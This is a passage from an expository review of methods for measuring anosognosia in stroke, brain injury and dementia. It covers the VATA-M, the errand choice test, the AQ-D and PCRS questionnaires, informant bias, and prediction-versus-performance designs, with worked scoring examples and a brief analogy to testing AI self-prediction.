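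Part of the gap between these figures and 40% is probably because most interviews cover the paralysis itself, while the VATA-M covers its consequences. The 89-year-old woman who insisted that she could climb stairs might pass an interview and still fail the VATA-M. Della Sala and colleagues also point out that most of their patients were well past the first weeks after the stroke. By then patients have heard about their paralysis many times from therapists and can answer a general question about it correctly.

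With the VATA-M, unawareness was about as common after right-hemisphere damage (42%) as after left-hemisphere damage (40%). The true rates may be equal, but hopeful patients and pessimistic caregivers would widen the gap between their ratings in both groups. This could make the rates look alike even if anosognosia for paralysis were much rarer after left-hemisphere damage. There is a strong case for testing patients with left-hemisphere damage, and the VATA-M makes it possible to test more of them, but the evidence that 40% of them are unaware of their paralysis is much weaker.

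### The errand choice test

Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala (2017), in *Unawareness for Motor Impairment and Distorted Perception of Task Difficulty*, tried a method that needs neither a caregiver nor a self-rating, so a habit of giving low ratings cannot affect the result. In their errand choice test, patients see drawings of two everyday tasks and choose the one that would be easier for them in their current situation. Usually one task takes one hand, such as combing your hair, and the other takes two, such as folding a sheet. The test has 16 such pairs, plus two check pairs in which one task is far easier for anybody, such as drinking from a glass compared with pulling up a plant by its roots.

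The scoring is based on the answers of 64 healthy volunteers, who went through the pairs twice, first as themselves and then imagining that they could not move one arm. As themselves, 53% thought that rubbing their nose would be easier than clapping. When they imagined the paralysis, 98% did. A patient who chooses nose-rubbing therefore gets the difference, 45 points. Choosing a one-handed task that nearly everyone prefers anyway earns far fewer points, only 6 for one pair. The points for all 16 pairs add up to 405. Volunteers who imagined the paralysis averaged 389, and Cocchini and colleagues set the cut-off for unawareness at 318.

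They tested 73 patients with a weak or paralysed arm. Two failed a check pair, and 22 of the remaining 71 (31%) scored below 318. These averages show what the unaware patients were doing:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Volunteers imagining a paralysed arm | 389 |
| Aware patients | 387 |
| Volunteers answering as themselves | 241 |
| Unaware patients | 236 |

The unaware patients chose much as people with two working arms do. Cocchini and colleagues conclude that these patients still know how demanding each task is, but fail to take their own paralysis into account. They infer this knowledge from how closely the patients' choices resembled the volunteers', as patients made only one choice per pair. Beccherle and colleagues incorrectly describe the test as though patients had judged the tasks in general and then, separately, their own difficulty with them.

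The averages alone are weak evidence for that inference. A patient who guessed at random on every pair would average about 203 points, which is not far below 236 given how widely individual scores varied. The check pairs are better evidence. Three out of four random guessers would fail at least one of them, but only two of the 73 patients did, so very few can have been guessing.

The scoring removes the difficulty confound, which is the error of mistaking knowledge of the tasks for self-knowledge. A patient who knew only which tasks are hard for people in general would choose like a healthy volunteer, score about 241 and fail. To pass, the patient also has to allow for the paralysed arm. Researchers have to rule out the same confound when a language model predicts its own success.

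An aware patient could still fail by overlooking the words "in your current situation" and answering for people in general. They would then make the same choices as an unaware patient. The check pairs would not reveal the mistake, because their answer is the same either way.

All 71 patients had also taken the arm section of the VATA-M, and 19 of them (27%) got a different result on the two tests:

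| | Unaware on errand choice | Aware on errand choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaware on VATA-M** | 18 | 15 |
| **Aware on VATA-M** | 4 | 34 |

Chance variation in the errand choice scores is unlikely to explain most of this, since they correlated at 0.91 when 28 patients repeated the test one to three days later. The 15 patients who were unaware only on the VATA-M overrated themselves but mostly chose the one-handed tasks. They may have some knowledge of the paralysis that guides their choices without affecting their ratings. The stricter cut-off on the errand choice test could also explain the difference, as could caregivers who exaggerate a patient's difficulties, which can produce a high VATA-M score but doesn't affect the patient's choices.

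The four patients with the opposite result had VATA-M discrepancy scores of −7.5, −2, 0 and 1, none of them close to the cutoff for unawareness. They rated their difficulties about as severe as their caregivers did, or more severe, yet they often chose the two-handed task as the easier one. Cocchini and colleagues think such patients may be at particular risk, because they acknowledge their impairment but may still attempt things they cannot do safely. Some of the four may have misread the question, which an examiner could check by asking them to explain their choices.

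## Questionnaires answered by patients and by people who know them

Dementia and brain injury affect many abilities that are hard to draw or demonstrate at the bedside, such as keeping appointments, handling money or controlling one's temper. To find out whether patients know about these problems, researchers usually compare the patient's answers with an informant's, as in the VATA-M. The informant is most often a spouse or adult child.

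### The Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia

Migliorelli and colleagues introduced the Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia (AQ-D) in 1995, in *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*. Researchers have used it more than any other validated instrument that Alexander and colleagues found. It has 30 questions, some about thinking and everyday tasks and the rest about mood and behaviour. The patient answers form A. The caregiver does not see the patient's answers and completes form B, which has the same questions in the third person. Each answer scores 0 (never), 1 (sometimes), 2 (usually) or 3 (always), so the total on each form ranges from 0 to 90.

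Suppose Anna, who has Alzheimer's disease, answers "never" to 20 of the questions, "sometimes" to eight and "usually" to two, for a total of 12. Her daughter answers "never" to two, "sometimes" to 20 and "usually" to eight, for a total of 36. The AQ-D score is the form B total minus the form A total, so Anna scores 24. As on the VATA-M, a positive score means that the caregiver reports more problems than the patient does.

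Published descriptions of the scoring are not always reliable. *Anosognosia Is a Significant Predictor of Apathy in Alzheimer's Disease*, a study from Buenos Aires, gives the subtraction as form A minus form B but still interprets positive scores as unawareness. That formula would class the patients who complain most as the least aware, so it is presumably an error in the write-up. The number of questions also varies. The Brazilian version in *Cognitive anosognosia and behavioral changes in probable Alzheimer's disease patients* has 42, which raises the maximum on each form to 126, so a score of 24 on that version is a proportionally smaller disagreement than Anna's.

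### Totals and counts can rank patients differently

Anna's daughter gave a higher rating than Anna did on 24 questions, but never by more than one point. The table compares Anna with two other invented patients, Bernard and Clara. The last column counts the questions on which the caregiver's rating is at least two points higher than the patient's.

| Patient | How the caregiver's answers differ | Total difference | Large discrepancies |
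|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 point higher on 24 questions | 24 | 0 |
| Bernard | 3 points higher on 6 questions | 18 | 6 |
| Clara | 2 points higher on 6 questions, 3 points lower on 4 | 0 | 6 |

Anna is the least aware of the three by the total but fully aware by the count. Clara is fully aware by the total, but she and Bernard are equally unaware by the count.

The count is probably fairer to Anna. She may know her problems perfectly well and differ from her daughter only in response style, saying "never" where her daughter would say "sometimes". Bernard answers "never" for six problems that his wife says he always has, and a difference in how they use the scale is unlikely to explain that. But a count with a two-point threshold will miss a patient who really does underrate every problem slightly. Clara's total is misleading because she overlooks some problems and exaggerates others, and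 the errors cancel out.

Some questionnaires can be scored only by counting the questions on which patient and informant disagree. *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia* used one of these, the Measurement of Anosognosia Instrument, which has 15 yes/no questions. As stated, the scoring rule gives a patient who admits to a problem the informant hasn't noticed the same point as a patient who denies a problem the informant has noticed.

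A single total also doesn't show which deficits a patient is unaware of. In *Two domains of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, researchers gave the AQ-D to 170 patients and used factor analysis to group its questions. One group covered memory, orientation, calculation and similar abilities, and the other covered irritability, selfishness and inappropriate emotions. A patient who knows that his memory is failing but not that he has become short-tempered can therefore get the same total as one with the opposite pattern, though their families will need different advice.

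### The Patient Competency Rating Scale

The neuropsychologist George Prigatano developed the Patient Competency Rating Scale (PCRS) for people with traumatic brain injury. It has 30 questions on practical tasks, thinking, emotional control and dealing with other people. The patient and an informant each rate how easily the patient can do something, from 1 (cannot do) to 5 (can do with ease). The score is the patient's total minus the informant's, so a positive score means that the patient rates their own abilities higher than the informant does.

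Suppose a man had a head injury a year ago, and he and his wife each answer the same 30 questions about him. On 18 questions, both answer 4. On eight more, he answers 4 and she answers 3. On the last four, which concern his temper, his money, planning his day and noticing when he has upset someone, he answers 5 and she answers 2. His total is 124 and hers is 104, so his discrepancy score is the difference, 20.

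Eslami-Amirabadi, Scheffler and colleagues (2026), in *Additive effect of patient anosognosia and theory of mind deficit*, count a difference of more than 20 points as clinically meaningful, a cut-off they credit to Sherer and colleagues. The man falls just short of it, and would have exceeded it if his wife had rated his temper at 1 instead of 2. The total is a poor guide to how much help he needs, because he has four large discrepancies, all on matters that could lose him his savings or his marriage.

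Eslami-Amirabadi and colleagues gave the PCRS to 163 patients in the early stages of several kinds of dementia and related disorders, and to 42 healthy volunteers. Each participant's study partner acted as the informant.

| Group | Number | Average score | Above 20 | Below −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 42 | −5.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 57 | 10.9 | 18 | 3 |
| Frontotemporal dementia, behavioural type | 38 | 15.5 | 15 | 1 |
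| Corticobasal syndrome | 14 | 11.9 | 5 | 0 |
| Progressive supranuclear palsy | 18 | 4.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Primary progressive aphasia, non-fluent or unspecified | 12 | 5.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Primary progressive aphasia, semantic type | 24 | −1.1 | 4 | 2 |

The paper's headline rates of anosognosia combine the last two columns. On this measure, half of the 12 patients with non-fluent or unspecified aphasia had anosognosia, the highest rate of any group. But two of those six patients had rated themselves more than 20 points worse than their partners did, so they were not overlooking their deficits. Across all the patients, 57 (35%) were beyond the cut-off in either direction, and 48 (29%) had overrated themselves. The 29% figure is the better estimate of anosognosia. Averages can also hide disagreement. The patients with semantic aphasia had an average discrepancy of almost zero, although a quarter of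 them disagreed with their partners by more than 20 points.

The healthy volunteers rated themselves about five points lower than their partners did, so their average score was about −5, with a standard deviation of 8.6. A score of 20 is about three standard deviations above that average, while −20 is only 1.7 below it. Using a cut-off of 20 points in both directions therefore makes it harder to be classed as overrating oneself than as underrating oneself.

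### Relatives, staff and questions about change

The informant on the PCRS can be a relative or a clinician. The choice could decide the result for the man with the head injury, because he would cross the cut-off if a therapist rated him just one point lower than his wife did on a single question. His wife sees him tired in the evening and arguing about money. A therapist sees him only for an hour at a time, doing structured tasks in a quiet room, but can compare him with many other patients and has less reason to feel hurt or hopeful.

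Which informant is better also depends on the question. Sherer and colleagues designed the Awareness Questionnaire, another instrument for traumatic brain injury, with separate forms for the patient, a relative and a clinician. Its 17 questions ask how the patient's abilities compare with those before the injury, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). A clinician who met the patient after the injury has to guess whether he used to lose his temper, or ask the family, in which case the clinician's rating is no longer independent of the relative's. The PCRS avoids this problem by asking only what the patient can do now.

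A patient who knows his own abilities well can also correctly give different answers on the two questionnaires. A man who has always been short-tempered would be right to rate his control of his temper as 2 on the PCRS and 3 (about the same as before) on the Awareness Questionnaire.

Dementia researchers also ask about change. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* (Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues, 2021) describes two widely used questionnaires. The Cognitive Change Index has 20 questions about recent changes, 12 on memory, five on attention and planning, and three on language. The Everyday Cognition Questionnaire (ECog) asks the patient and an informant to compare the patient's memory, language, spatial abilities, planning, organisation and divided attention with ten years ago. The informant must therefore have known the patient for at least that long, and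 the patient must remember how well they functioned then. A patient who reports little change could have forgotten their earlier abilities rather than misjudged their current ones.

One remedy is to ask both a relative and a clinician, as the Dementia Deficits Scale does, and compare the patient's answers with each of theirs separately. If the relative and clinician agree with each other but not with the patient, the evidence for unawareness is much stronger than from either comparison alone. Alexander and colleagues note that this takes longer, and that it is unclear how to combine the two scores into one. It may be better to keep them separate, because disagreement between the informants is also informative. On the VATA-M, relatives and professionals differed by only about two points out of 36, but they were rating visible actions like climbing stairs. They would probably agree less about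 someone's temper.

### The IDEAL cohort

Martyr, Gamble and colleagues (2022), in *Predictors of Awareness of Functional Ability in People with Dementia*, give the most detailed comparison of patients' and informants' answers. They analysed 1,227 pairs of patients and informants from IDEAL, a British study of people with dementia who live at home. The patients were 76 on average and mostly had mild dementia, and 82% of the informants were their spouses or partners.

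The patient and informant in each pair completed one or both of two questionnaires. The Functional Activities Questionnaire has 11 questions, each scored from 0 to 3, about instrumental tasks such as managing money and medicines. The Dependence Scale covers more basic care, such as help with dressing or eating, and has a maximum score of 15. Higher scores mean more difficulty on both, and Martyr and colleagues subtracted the patient's total from the informant's.

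| | Instrumental tasks (0–33) | Basic care (0–15) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,146 | 1,121 |
| Patients' average rating | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| Informants' average rating | 17.8 | 5.6 |
| Average difference | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Patient reported less difficulty | 936 (82%) | 780 (70%) |
| Same total | 50 (4%) | 167 (15%) |
| Patient reported more difficulty | 160 (14.0%) | 174 (15.5%) |

On average, the patients acknowledged impairment, scoring themselves at twice the instrumental questionnaire's threshold of 5. But their informants gave them scores nearly eight points higher. Only 207 pairs (18%) gave scores within two points of each other.

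Agreement was better on basic care, where 410 pairs (37%) scored within one point of each other. Martyr and colleagues caution that this may be an artefact. The Dependence Scale has a narrower range and asks about needs such as tube feeding, which hardly anyone with mild dementia has. Patient and informant will both answer no to those questions, so their agreement on them is not evidence of the patient's self-knowledge.

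The two difference scores correlated at 0.59. Martyr and colleagues call this a high correlation and suggest that the instrumental questionnaire may be enough on its own. This seems to overstate the agreement, because the scores share only about a third of their variation. Many patients who look unaware on one will look fairly aware on the other. Some of the mismatch must be measurement error, but a clinician who wants to know whether a patient recognises the need for help with washing should ask about that directly.

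About one patient in seven reported more difficulty than their informant did, in one case by 22 points. Martyr and colleagues read a smaller difference as greater awareness, and their regressions (which estimate how much each factor adds to or subtracts from the score) keep the sign of the difference. A patient at −10 therefore counts as more aware than one who agrees exactly with the informant, and anything that makes people judge themselves more negatively will look like a cause of good awareness.

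The way the researchers collected the answers could also have widened the gap. A trained researcher questioned the patients face to face, while the informants filled in forms themselves. It is easier to report someone else's problems privately on a form than to admit one's own to an interviewer.

### Why an informant is not a neutral standard

The difference score rises when the informant sees more problems, regardless of how aware the patient is. In IDEAL, informants rated their own stress on a scale from 0 to 60. Each extra point was associated with an increase of 0.22 in the difference score for instrumental tasks, or 0.13 after adjusting for the patient's age, diagnosis, mood, memory and other factors. Two patients alike in all these respects would be expected to differ by 2.6 points if their informants' stress ratings were 20 points apart, which is a third of the average difference score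 in the whole cohort. The link between stress and disagreement among 916 couples, described earlier, comes from the same cohort, so it is not independent confirmation.

The direction of the link is no clearer in the study by Eslami-Amirabadi and colleagues, who treat the patient's anosognosia as the predictor and the caregiver's distress as the outcome. Each extra point on the PCRS difference was associated with 0.21 points more distress on a 60-point scale, but they too measured both at about the same time. They cite evidence that support programmes reduce caregivers' distress, so an experiment with such a programme could help clarify the direction. If the programme also reduced the PCRS difference while the patients' own answers and abilities stayed the same, part of the original difference must have come from the caregiver.

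Martyr and colleagues expected patients with more neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation or apathy, to show smaller gaps between their own ratings and their informants' ratings, but each additional symptom went with a gap about 0.65 points larger. However, the informants also reported the symptoms. An informant who tends to see the worst will list more symptoms and report more trouble with shopping and money, so the number of symptoms will correlate with the gap even if the patient is perfectly aware.

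Mood affects the patient's side of the subtraction too:

| Group in IDEAL | Average difference, instrumental tasks |
|---|---|
| Patient not depressed | 8.7 |
| Patient depressed | 6.0 |
| Informant not depressed | 7.7 |
| Informant depressed | 9.2 |
| Informant gives less than 1 hour of care a day | 4.7 |
| 1–10 hours | 8.9 |
| More than 10 hours | 8.7 |

Martyr and colleagues suggest that depressed people may judge themselves more realistically. But they may also exaggerate their difficulties, which would bring their ratings closer to a pessimistic informant's without making them more accurate. The study had no objective test of what the patients could do, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference between depressed and other informants is smaller and could be due to chance.

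Martyr and colleagues argue that calculating the difference between the patient's and the carer's ratings reduces some of the bias in the questionnaires. It only reduces bias that both people share, such as when a badly worded question makes everybody report too much difficulty. If a proud patient understates the difficulty and an exhausted carer overstates it, subtracting one rating from the other adds their errors together.

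The figures for hours of care are the hardest to interpret. Informants who gave less than an hour of care a day disagreed with patients much less than other informants did, and a gap of 2.8 points between the groups remained after adjustment. These informants may have seen too little to notice the problems, or the patients may have needed less help, which leaves less to disagree about, just as a mild weakness limits the possible score on the VATA-M. Informants with limited contact can still be useful. Cacciamani and colleagues cite a study in which informants' ratings predicted patients' cognitive decline better than chance, even when the informant was not the patient's spouse, lived elsewhere or spoke to the patient less than daily.

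### Reliability and cut-offs

De Ruijter and colleagues single out the AQ-D for its high reliability. Its internal consistency and its intrarater reliability (the agreement between repeated ratings by the same person) are both 0.90 to 0.91. But ratings can be very reliable without being accurate, as when a daughter is always too pessimistic. The difference between two reliable ratings can also be much less reliable than either of them.

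*Abridged Scale for the Screening Anosognosia in Patients With Dementia* shortens the AQ-D from thirty questions to nine to suit busy clinics, using data from 352 patients with Alzheimer's disease. The short version's internal consistency is 0.79, higher than the 0.73 to 0.75 or so that the standard formula for shortened tests predicts for nine typical AQ-D questions. Its classifications agreed well with those of the full version, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. As with the MUNA, some of this agreement is inevitable because the versions share questions, and any fault in the informants' ratings also affects the short version.

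The evidence on the PCRS is less clear. Eslami-Amirabadi and colleagues describe it as extensively validated, while Cacciamani and colleagues found that few studies had explored the measurement properties of such questionnaires. Both could be right, since Prigatano designed the scale for head injuries and others later adopted it for dementia.

A diagnosis can also change over time. The researchers in Buenos Aires reassessed 154 patients with the AQ-D after one to four years:

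| | Anosognosia at follow-up | No anosognosia at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Anosognosia at first** | 50 | 17 |
| **No anosognosia at first** | 32 | 55 |

Of the 67 patients who had anosognosia at the start, 17 (25%) lost the diagnosis. The researchers conclude that remission is rare because these patients made up only 11% of the whole sample, but that sample includes people who had no anosognosia to lose. They suggest that the 17 may have learned from being repeatedly confronted with their limitations. Some may also have been close to the cut-off at the start, so a slight improvement in their caregiver's mood by the second assessment would have been enough to remove the diagnosis.

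De Ruijter and colleagues describe the cut-offs for separating aware from unaware patients on patient–caregiver questionnaires as mostly arbitrary. Alexander and colleagues found 30 validated instruments, only four of which had such a cut-off. Some researchers calculate the average difference between patients' and caregivers' ratings in their own clinic and count patients as unaware if their difference is more than one standard deviation above it. If the differences follow a bell curve, this method classes about 16% of patients as unaware in every clinic, however aware they are, so it cannot be used to estimate how common anosognosia is.

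Such a rule can be strict. In IDEAL, the average difference on instrumental tasks was 7.8 with a standard deviation of 8.1, which would put the cut-off at about 16 points out of 33. If an informant gave the average rating of 17.8, the patient would have to report almost no difficulty for the difference to exceed the cut-off.

A cut-off also depends on whom the researchers tested. Gambina, Valbusa and colleagues (2012) note in *The Italian Validation of the Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia in Alzheimer's Disease* that norms for the AQ-D had come only from Argentina and Japan. They tested 130 patients and their caregivers in Verona, Padua and Trapani to provide European norms. Families in different countries may differ in how freely they complain about an ageing parent and in how much cooking or banking they expect that parent to do, so a score that is ordinary in one country could be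 unusual in another.

### Many instruments, few of them validated

Alexander and colleagues' 2020 review lists 76 measures, including every named or standardised method they found, from questionnaires to single questions in a longer interview. Thirty had some validation data from people with dementia, counting any published check of validity, reliability or internal consistency. Only 160 of the 345 articles used one of these measures, and in 28 articles the researchers had modified an established measure, so the earlier validation no longer strictly applied.

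De Ruijter and colleagues counted 49 instruments in 46 articles. Their total is lower partly because they searched mainly one database and had one reviewer select the articles.

| Type of instrument | Number | With measurement properties reported |
|---|---|---|
| Patient compared with caregiver | 25 | 10 |
| Clinician's rating | 10 | 6 |
| Prediction compared with performance | 14 | 3 |

The patient–caregiver questionnaires ranged from 9 to 108 questions. De Ruijter and colleagues recommend the Clinical Insight Rating scale and the nine-question AQ-D for routine use. They rejected tests that compare patients' predictions with their performance mainly because these take longer, not because they are less accurate.

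*Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Pathology* (2024) describes a brief measure of insight called the Cognitive Coding Form. Researchers tried it on 31 patients at a clinic and then on the records of 240 people, 80 each with Alzheimer's dementia, mild cognitive impairment and normal cognition. Comparing these groups can show whether scores get worse as the disease advances, but not whether a particular patient is unaware, because people with dementia also have more deficits to misjudge.

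Neither review found a gold standard for checking a new questionnaire, so researchers often validate one against another. For now, a clinic that uses the nine-question form would benefit from recording the carer's stress and the patient's mood at the same visit. If the gap between the patient's and carer's answers has widened six months later, staff can check whether the carer has also become more exhausted before concluding that the patient has become less aware.

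## Asking patients to predict a task and then perform it

If patients predict how a task will go and then attempt it in front of the examiner, a carer's stress cannot distort the result. The timing of the examiner's question matters, because patients may know about a problem in general, notice it while they are struggling with a task, or foresee it before they start. In *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation* (1989), Crosson and colleagues called these intellectual, emergent and anticipatory awareness.

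A man whose memory has been poor since a car accident has intellectual awareness if he knows that his memory is impaired. He has emergent awareness if he notices in a shop that he has forgotten what he came for. He has anticipatory awareness if he realises before leaving home that he will forget, and writes a list.

Crosson and colleagues arranged the three kinds of awareness as a pyramid with intellectual awareness at the base. In their view, patients cannot recognise a problem as it happens unless they know about the impairment, and they cannot foresee a problem without both lower levels. The pyramid was meant to help match practical strategies to patients. Patients who can foresee trouble can decide for themselves when they need a list. Those with only intellectual awareness are better off with a fixed habit, such as taking a list on every trip, and those with no awareness need other people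 to arrange things for them.

Researchers can test the pyramid. If each kind of awareness is either present or absent, the pyramid allows only four of the eight possible combinations: none, intellectual awareness alone, intellectual and emergent awareness, and all three. A patient who notices every failure but denies having an impairment would be a counterexample.

Toglia and Kirk rejected the hierarchy in *Understanding awareness deficits following brain injury* (2000). They distinguished people's knowledge and beliefs about their abilities from online awareness, which arises when people assess a particular task and monitor how it is going. Each can influence the other, and neither has to come first. Online awareness also depends on the task and the setting, so the man with the shopping list might foresee trouble in the shop but not in a meeting at work.

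Awareness varies from one deficit to another. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Jehkonen and colleagues, 2000) reports on 57 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew about their weakness but not their spatial neglect, and two knew about the neglect but not the weakness. These results fit Crosson's model if examiners assess its levels of awareness separately for each deficit. Patients who have emergent but not intellectual awareness of the same deficit are a more serious problem for the model.

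### Rating an action, trying it and rating it again

In *Anosognosia for plegia*, Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004) looked for separate forms of unawareness in 64 stroke patients with hemiplegia. The patients rated how well they could currently do tasks that need one hand, both hands or both legs, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as well as usual). If the examiner thought a rating was too high, they asked how the patient would go about the task. The patients then attempted three of the two-handed tasks and rated them again.

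Because the scale compares patients with their own past, someone who never learned to shuffle cards could correctly answer ten, since their ability has not changed. But familiar tasks have an advantage over most memory tests, because patients already know what they involve. They have tied knots all their lives, for example.

Aimola Davies and colleagues break down the results of the patients' interviews by the side of the brain damage:

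| Unaware of | Left-hemisphere damage | Right-hemisphere damage | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm paralysis or weakness | 0 of 22 | 12 of 42 | 12 of 64 (19%) |
| Leg paralysis or weakness | 2 of 22 | 12 of 41 | 14 of 63 (22%) |
| Problems with daily activities | 3 of 22 | 22 of 42 | 25 of 64 (39%) |

The last row may not be the proportion who overrated the two-handed tasks, because the interview included a separate question about eating, dressing, washing and getting about. The patients were on average 56 days past their stroke if the damage was in the right hemisphere and 79 days if it was in the left, which may be why so few denied the paralysis itself. Marcel and colleagues found that unawareness of its consequences was more persistent.

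Patients were blindfolded, asked to raise each limb, and then immediately asked how far it had moved, to test whether they noticed when a movement failed. Some patients who denied their paralysis in the interview had not noticed these failures. Others who denied it had noticed them but soon forgot, and went on believing that the limb worked. Some patients who acknowledged the paralysis also did not notice particular failures.

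The patients who noticed their failure and then forgot it seem to be a counterexample to Crosson's pyramid, since they had emergent awareness without intellectual awareness. The pyramid could be defended by saying that emergent awareness requires recognising a symptom, not just noticing that an arm has not moved. But nobody can recognise a symptom without some idea that they are impaired, so this defence makes the lower part of the hierarchy true by definition. Toglia and Kirk's account fits these patients better because it allows patients to notice a failure during the task without changing what they believe afterwards.

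The patients also differed in how they said they would manage the two-handed tasks. Some described using both hands, as if neither were paralysed. Others gave bizarre answers that imply they knew something was wrong, such as that they should use a robot or that the arm had a cold. A high rating alone therefore does not show that a patient has no knowledge of the paralysis.

Rating many tasks takes time. *A diagnostic test of unawareness of bilateral motor task abilities in anosognosia* (Nimmo-Smith, Marcel and Tegner, 2005) examined whether one or two questions would be enough, by looking for those that best predicted whether a patient consistently overestimated their ability on such tasks. Five questions, three about two-handed tasks and two about tasks for both legs, each correctly identified more than 80% of the patients who consistently overestimated themselves (sensitivity) and more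 than 80% of those who did not (specificity).

Suppose that 30 of 100 patients consistently overestimate themselves. A question with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would identify 24 of them, but it would also wrongly flag 14 of the other 70, so more than a third of the flagged patients would be false alarms. This accuracy is good enough for deciding whom to assess further. Nimmo-Smith and colleagues recommend one question of each kind at the bedside and seven questions for research, both alongside the usual questions about the paralysis.

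### "If I were in your present state"

Marcel and colleagues also put the questions in the third person. The examiner asked patients how well he could tie a knot, compared with his usual ability, if he were in their present state. Some patients who had overestimated their own ability did not overestimate the examiner's. They seemed to know how the paralysis would affect someone else's knot-tying without applying that knowledge to their own.

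House and Hodges described something similar in 1988. A patient can accurately judge what another disabled person can do, and agree that the other person's condition resembles their own, yet still overrate their own abilities. Marcel and colleagues interpret the result as split awareness, in which a patient both knows and does not know the same fact.

Pride is another possible explanation, because patients can admit that the examiner would be helpless without hurting their own pride. In the same study, men overestimated their ability to drive more often than women did, which might be because driving mattered more to them. The wording could also matter, because "if I were in your present state" draws attention to the patient's condition and may prompt them to think about it. The first-person question also mentions the patient's present state, but patients can answer it from habit without imagining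 anything.

Chance could also produce some of these cases. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, so if researchers select patients who gave a high first rating, the second will tend to be lower whatever the question is. To rule this out, researchers would need to count the patients who changed in the opposite direction, rating themselves realistically and the examiner too high. If the two groups were about the same size, there would be little reason to believe in split awareness.

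Aimola Davies and colleagues note that Berti and colleagues used a similar procedure in 1996 and found no difference between the two forms of the question. The third-person question is still worth asking, because it takes only a few seconds and a therapist can use a realistic answer. But such an answer is weak evidence that the patient secretly knows about the paralysis.

### Whether the lesson lasts

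A patient who rates a task at eight, fails it and then rates it at two may have changed only their view of that attempt, not of what they could manage tomorrow. In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) separated these judgements by asking for three ratings of each action. Patients predicted how well they would do it, tried it and rated how it had gone, and then predicted how well they could do it in future. With each rating, they also said how confident they were.

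The 26 patients had all had a right-hemisphere stroke within the previous four months, and 11 of them were anosognosic according to Berti's interview. Their left arms were almost completely paralysed, with an average strength of about 0.1 out of 5 in both groups, and none of them could do the two-handed actions. They attempted the actions once with the objects on their left, the side that patients with spatial neglect tend to ignore, and once with the objects on their right.

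Among the anosognosic patients, neglect seemed to affect how much they used the errors they noticed to revise their predictions, but not how they judged the attempt they had just made.

Kirsch and colleagues describe the revision with a Bayesian model, in which the new belief is an average of the old belief and the evidence, each weighted by its precision (how certain it is). Suppose two patients both predict a rating of 8 and then rate their attempt at 2. One gives the old belief and the evidence equal weight, so the new prediction is 8 − 0.5 × (8 − 2), or 5. The other gives the evidence a weight of 0.25, so the new prediction is 8 − 0.25 × (8 − 2), or 6.5. Both noticed that they had failed, but the second patient is more likely to try to carry a full tray the next day.

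Neglect could make patients less certain that they had failed on the left, which would weaken the failure as evidence. With only 11 anosognosic patients, though, it is hard to separate the effect of neglect from other problems. A larger stroke can cause worse neglect and also damage other abilities that patients need to revise their beliefs.

In Alzheimer's disease, memory loss can have much the same result. Cacciamani and colleagues describe patients who acknowledge right after a test that they did badly, and partly revise their view of themselves, but do not keep the revision. According to the "petrified self" theory, such patients still judge themselves by what they could do before the illness, because they keep old memories but lose new ones. Cacciamani and colleagues cite nine studies that partly support the theory.

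A high prediction the next day therefore has several possible causes. The patient may not have noticed the failure, may have noticed it but given it little weight, or may have forgotten it. An examiner can narrow these down by asking the patient to estimate their performance straight after the attempt and to make another prediction later. If the estimate is realistic and the later prediction is not, the patient must have noticed the failure.

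### One forecast, a forecast for each item, or an estimate afterwards

Memory tests are well suited to this method because the examiner can count the right answers. The simplest version asks for one forecast, such as how many words from a list the patient will remember. Cacciamani and colleagues give a formula that Hannesdottir and Morris used in Alzheimer's disease:

(estimated score − actual score) / maximum score × 100

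A woman who expects to remember 12 of 20 words but remembers 5 has a bias of (12 − 5) / 20 × 100, or 35 percentage points. Dividing by the maximum score allows comparisons between tests of different lengths, but it does not make the tests equally difficult.

The single forecast contains no information about which words she expected to remember. To find that out, the examiner has to ask about each word as she studies it. The table shows two invented patients who each say yes to 12 of the 20 words and then remember five:

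| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Words the patient expected to remember | 12 | 12 |
| Words the patient remembered | 5 | 5 |
| Remembered words that the patient had expected to remember | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Forgotten words that the patient had expected to remember | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Bias, in percentage points | 35 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Patient B said yes to 60% of the words she remembered and 60% of those she forgot, so her forecasts don't distinguish between the two. Patient A said yes to every word she later remembered. Pairing each word she remembered with each one she forgot gives 75 pairs. In 40 of them, only the remembered word got a yes. In the other 35, both words did, and these ties count as half, so her AUROC is (40 + 17.5) / 75, or 0.77.

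Measuring discrimination means comparing a patient's forecasts for successes with their forecasts for failures. This is impossible with a single forecast for the whole test, or with item forecasts if the patient fails every item. Kirsch and colleagues' patients could not do any of the actions, so their ratings can reveal overconfidence but not discrimination. To measure both, a researcher would have to add actions that the patients could still do with one hand.

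Predictions about a whole list and predictions about single items can give different impressions of the same disease. In *Global predictions of memory in Alzheimer's disease* (2000), Moulin, Perfect and Jones asked patients how many words they would recall, before and after they studied the list. The patients overestimated at first but became more realistic once they had seen the words. In *Evidence for intact memory monitoring in Alzheimer's disease* (2000), the same researchers found that patients' judgements of individual items were still sensitive to how easy each one was to remember.

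This sensitivity is good evidence that patients can still judge the material, but the difficulty confound could explain it. Most people find "elephant" easier to remember than "premise", and a patient who knows this can predict fairly well which words they will remember without knowing anything about their own memory. One remedy is to have healthy volunteers study the same list and use their results to predict which words the patient will remember. There is a case for self-knowledge only if the patient's own predictions are more accurate than those based on the volunteers. Researchers can use the same design with AI systems by asking a model to predict its success on each task before it tries.

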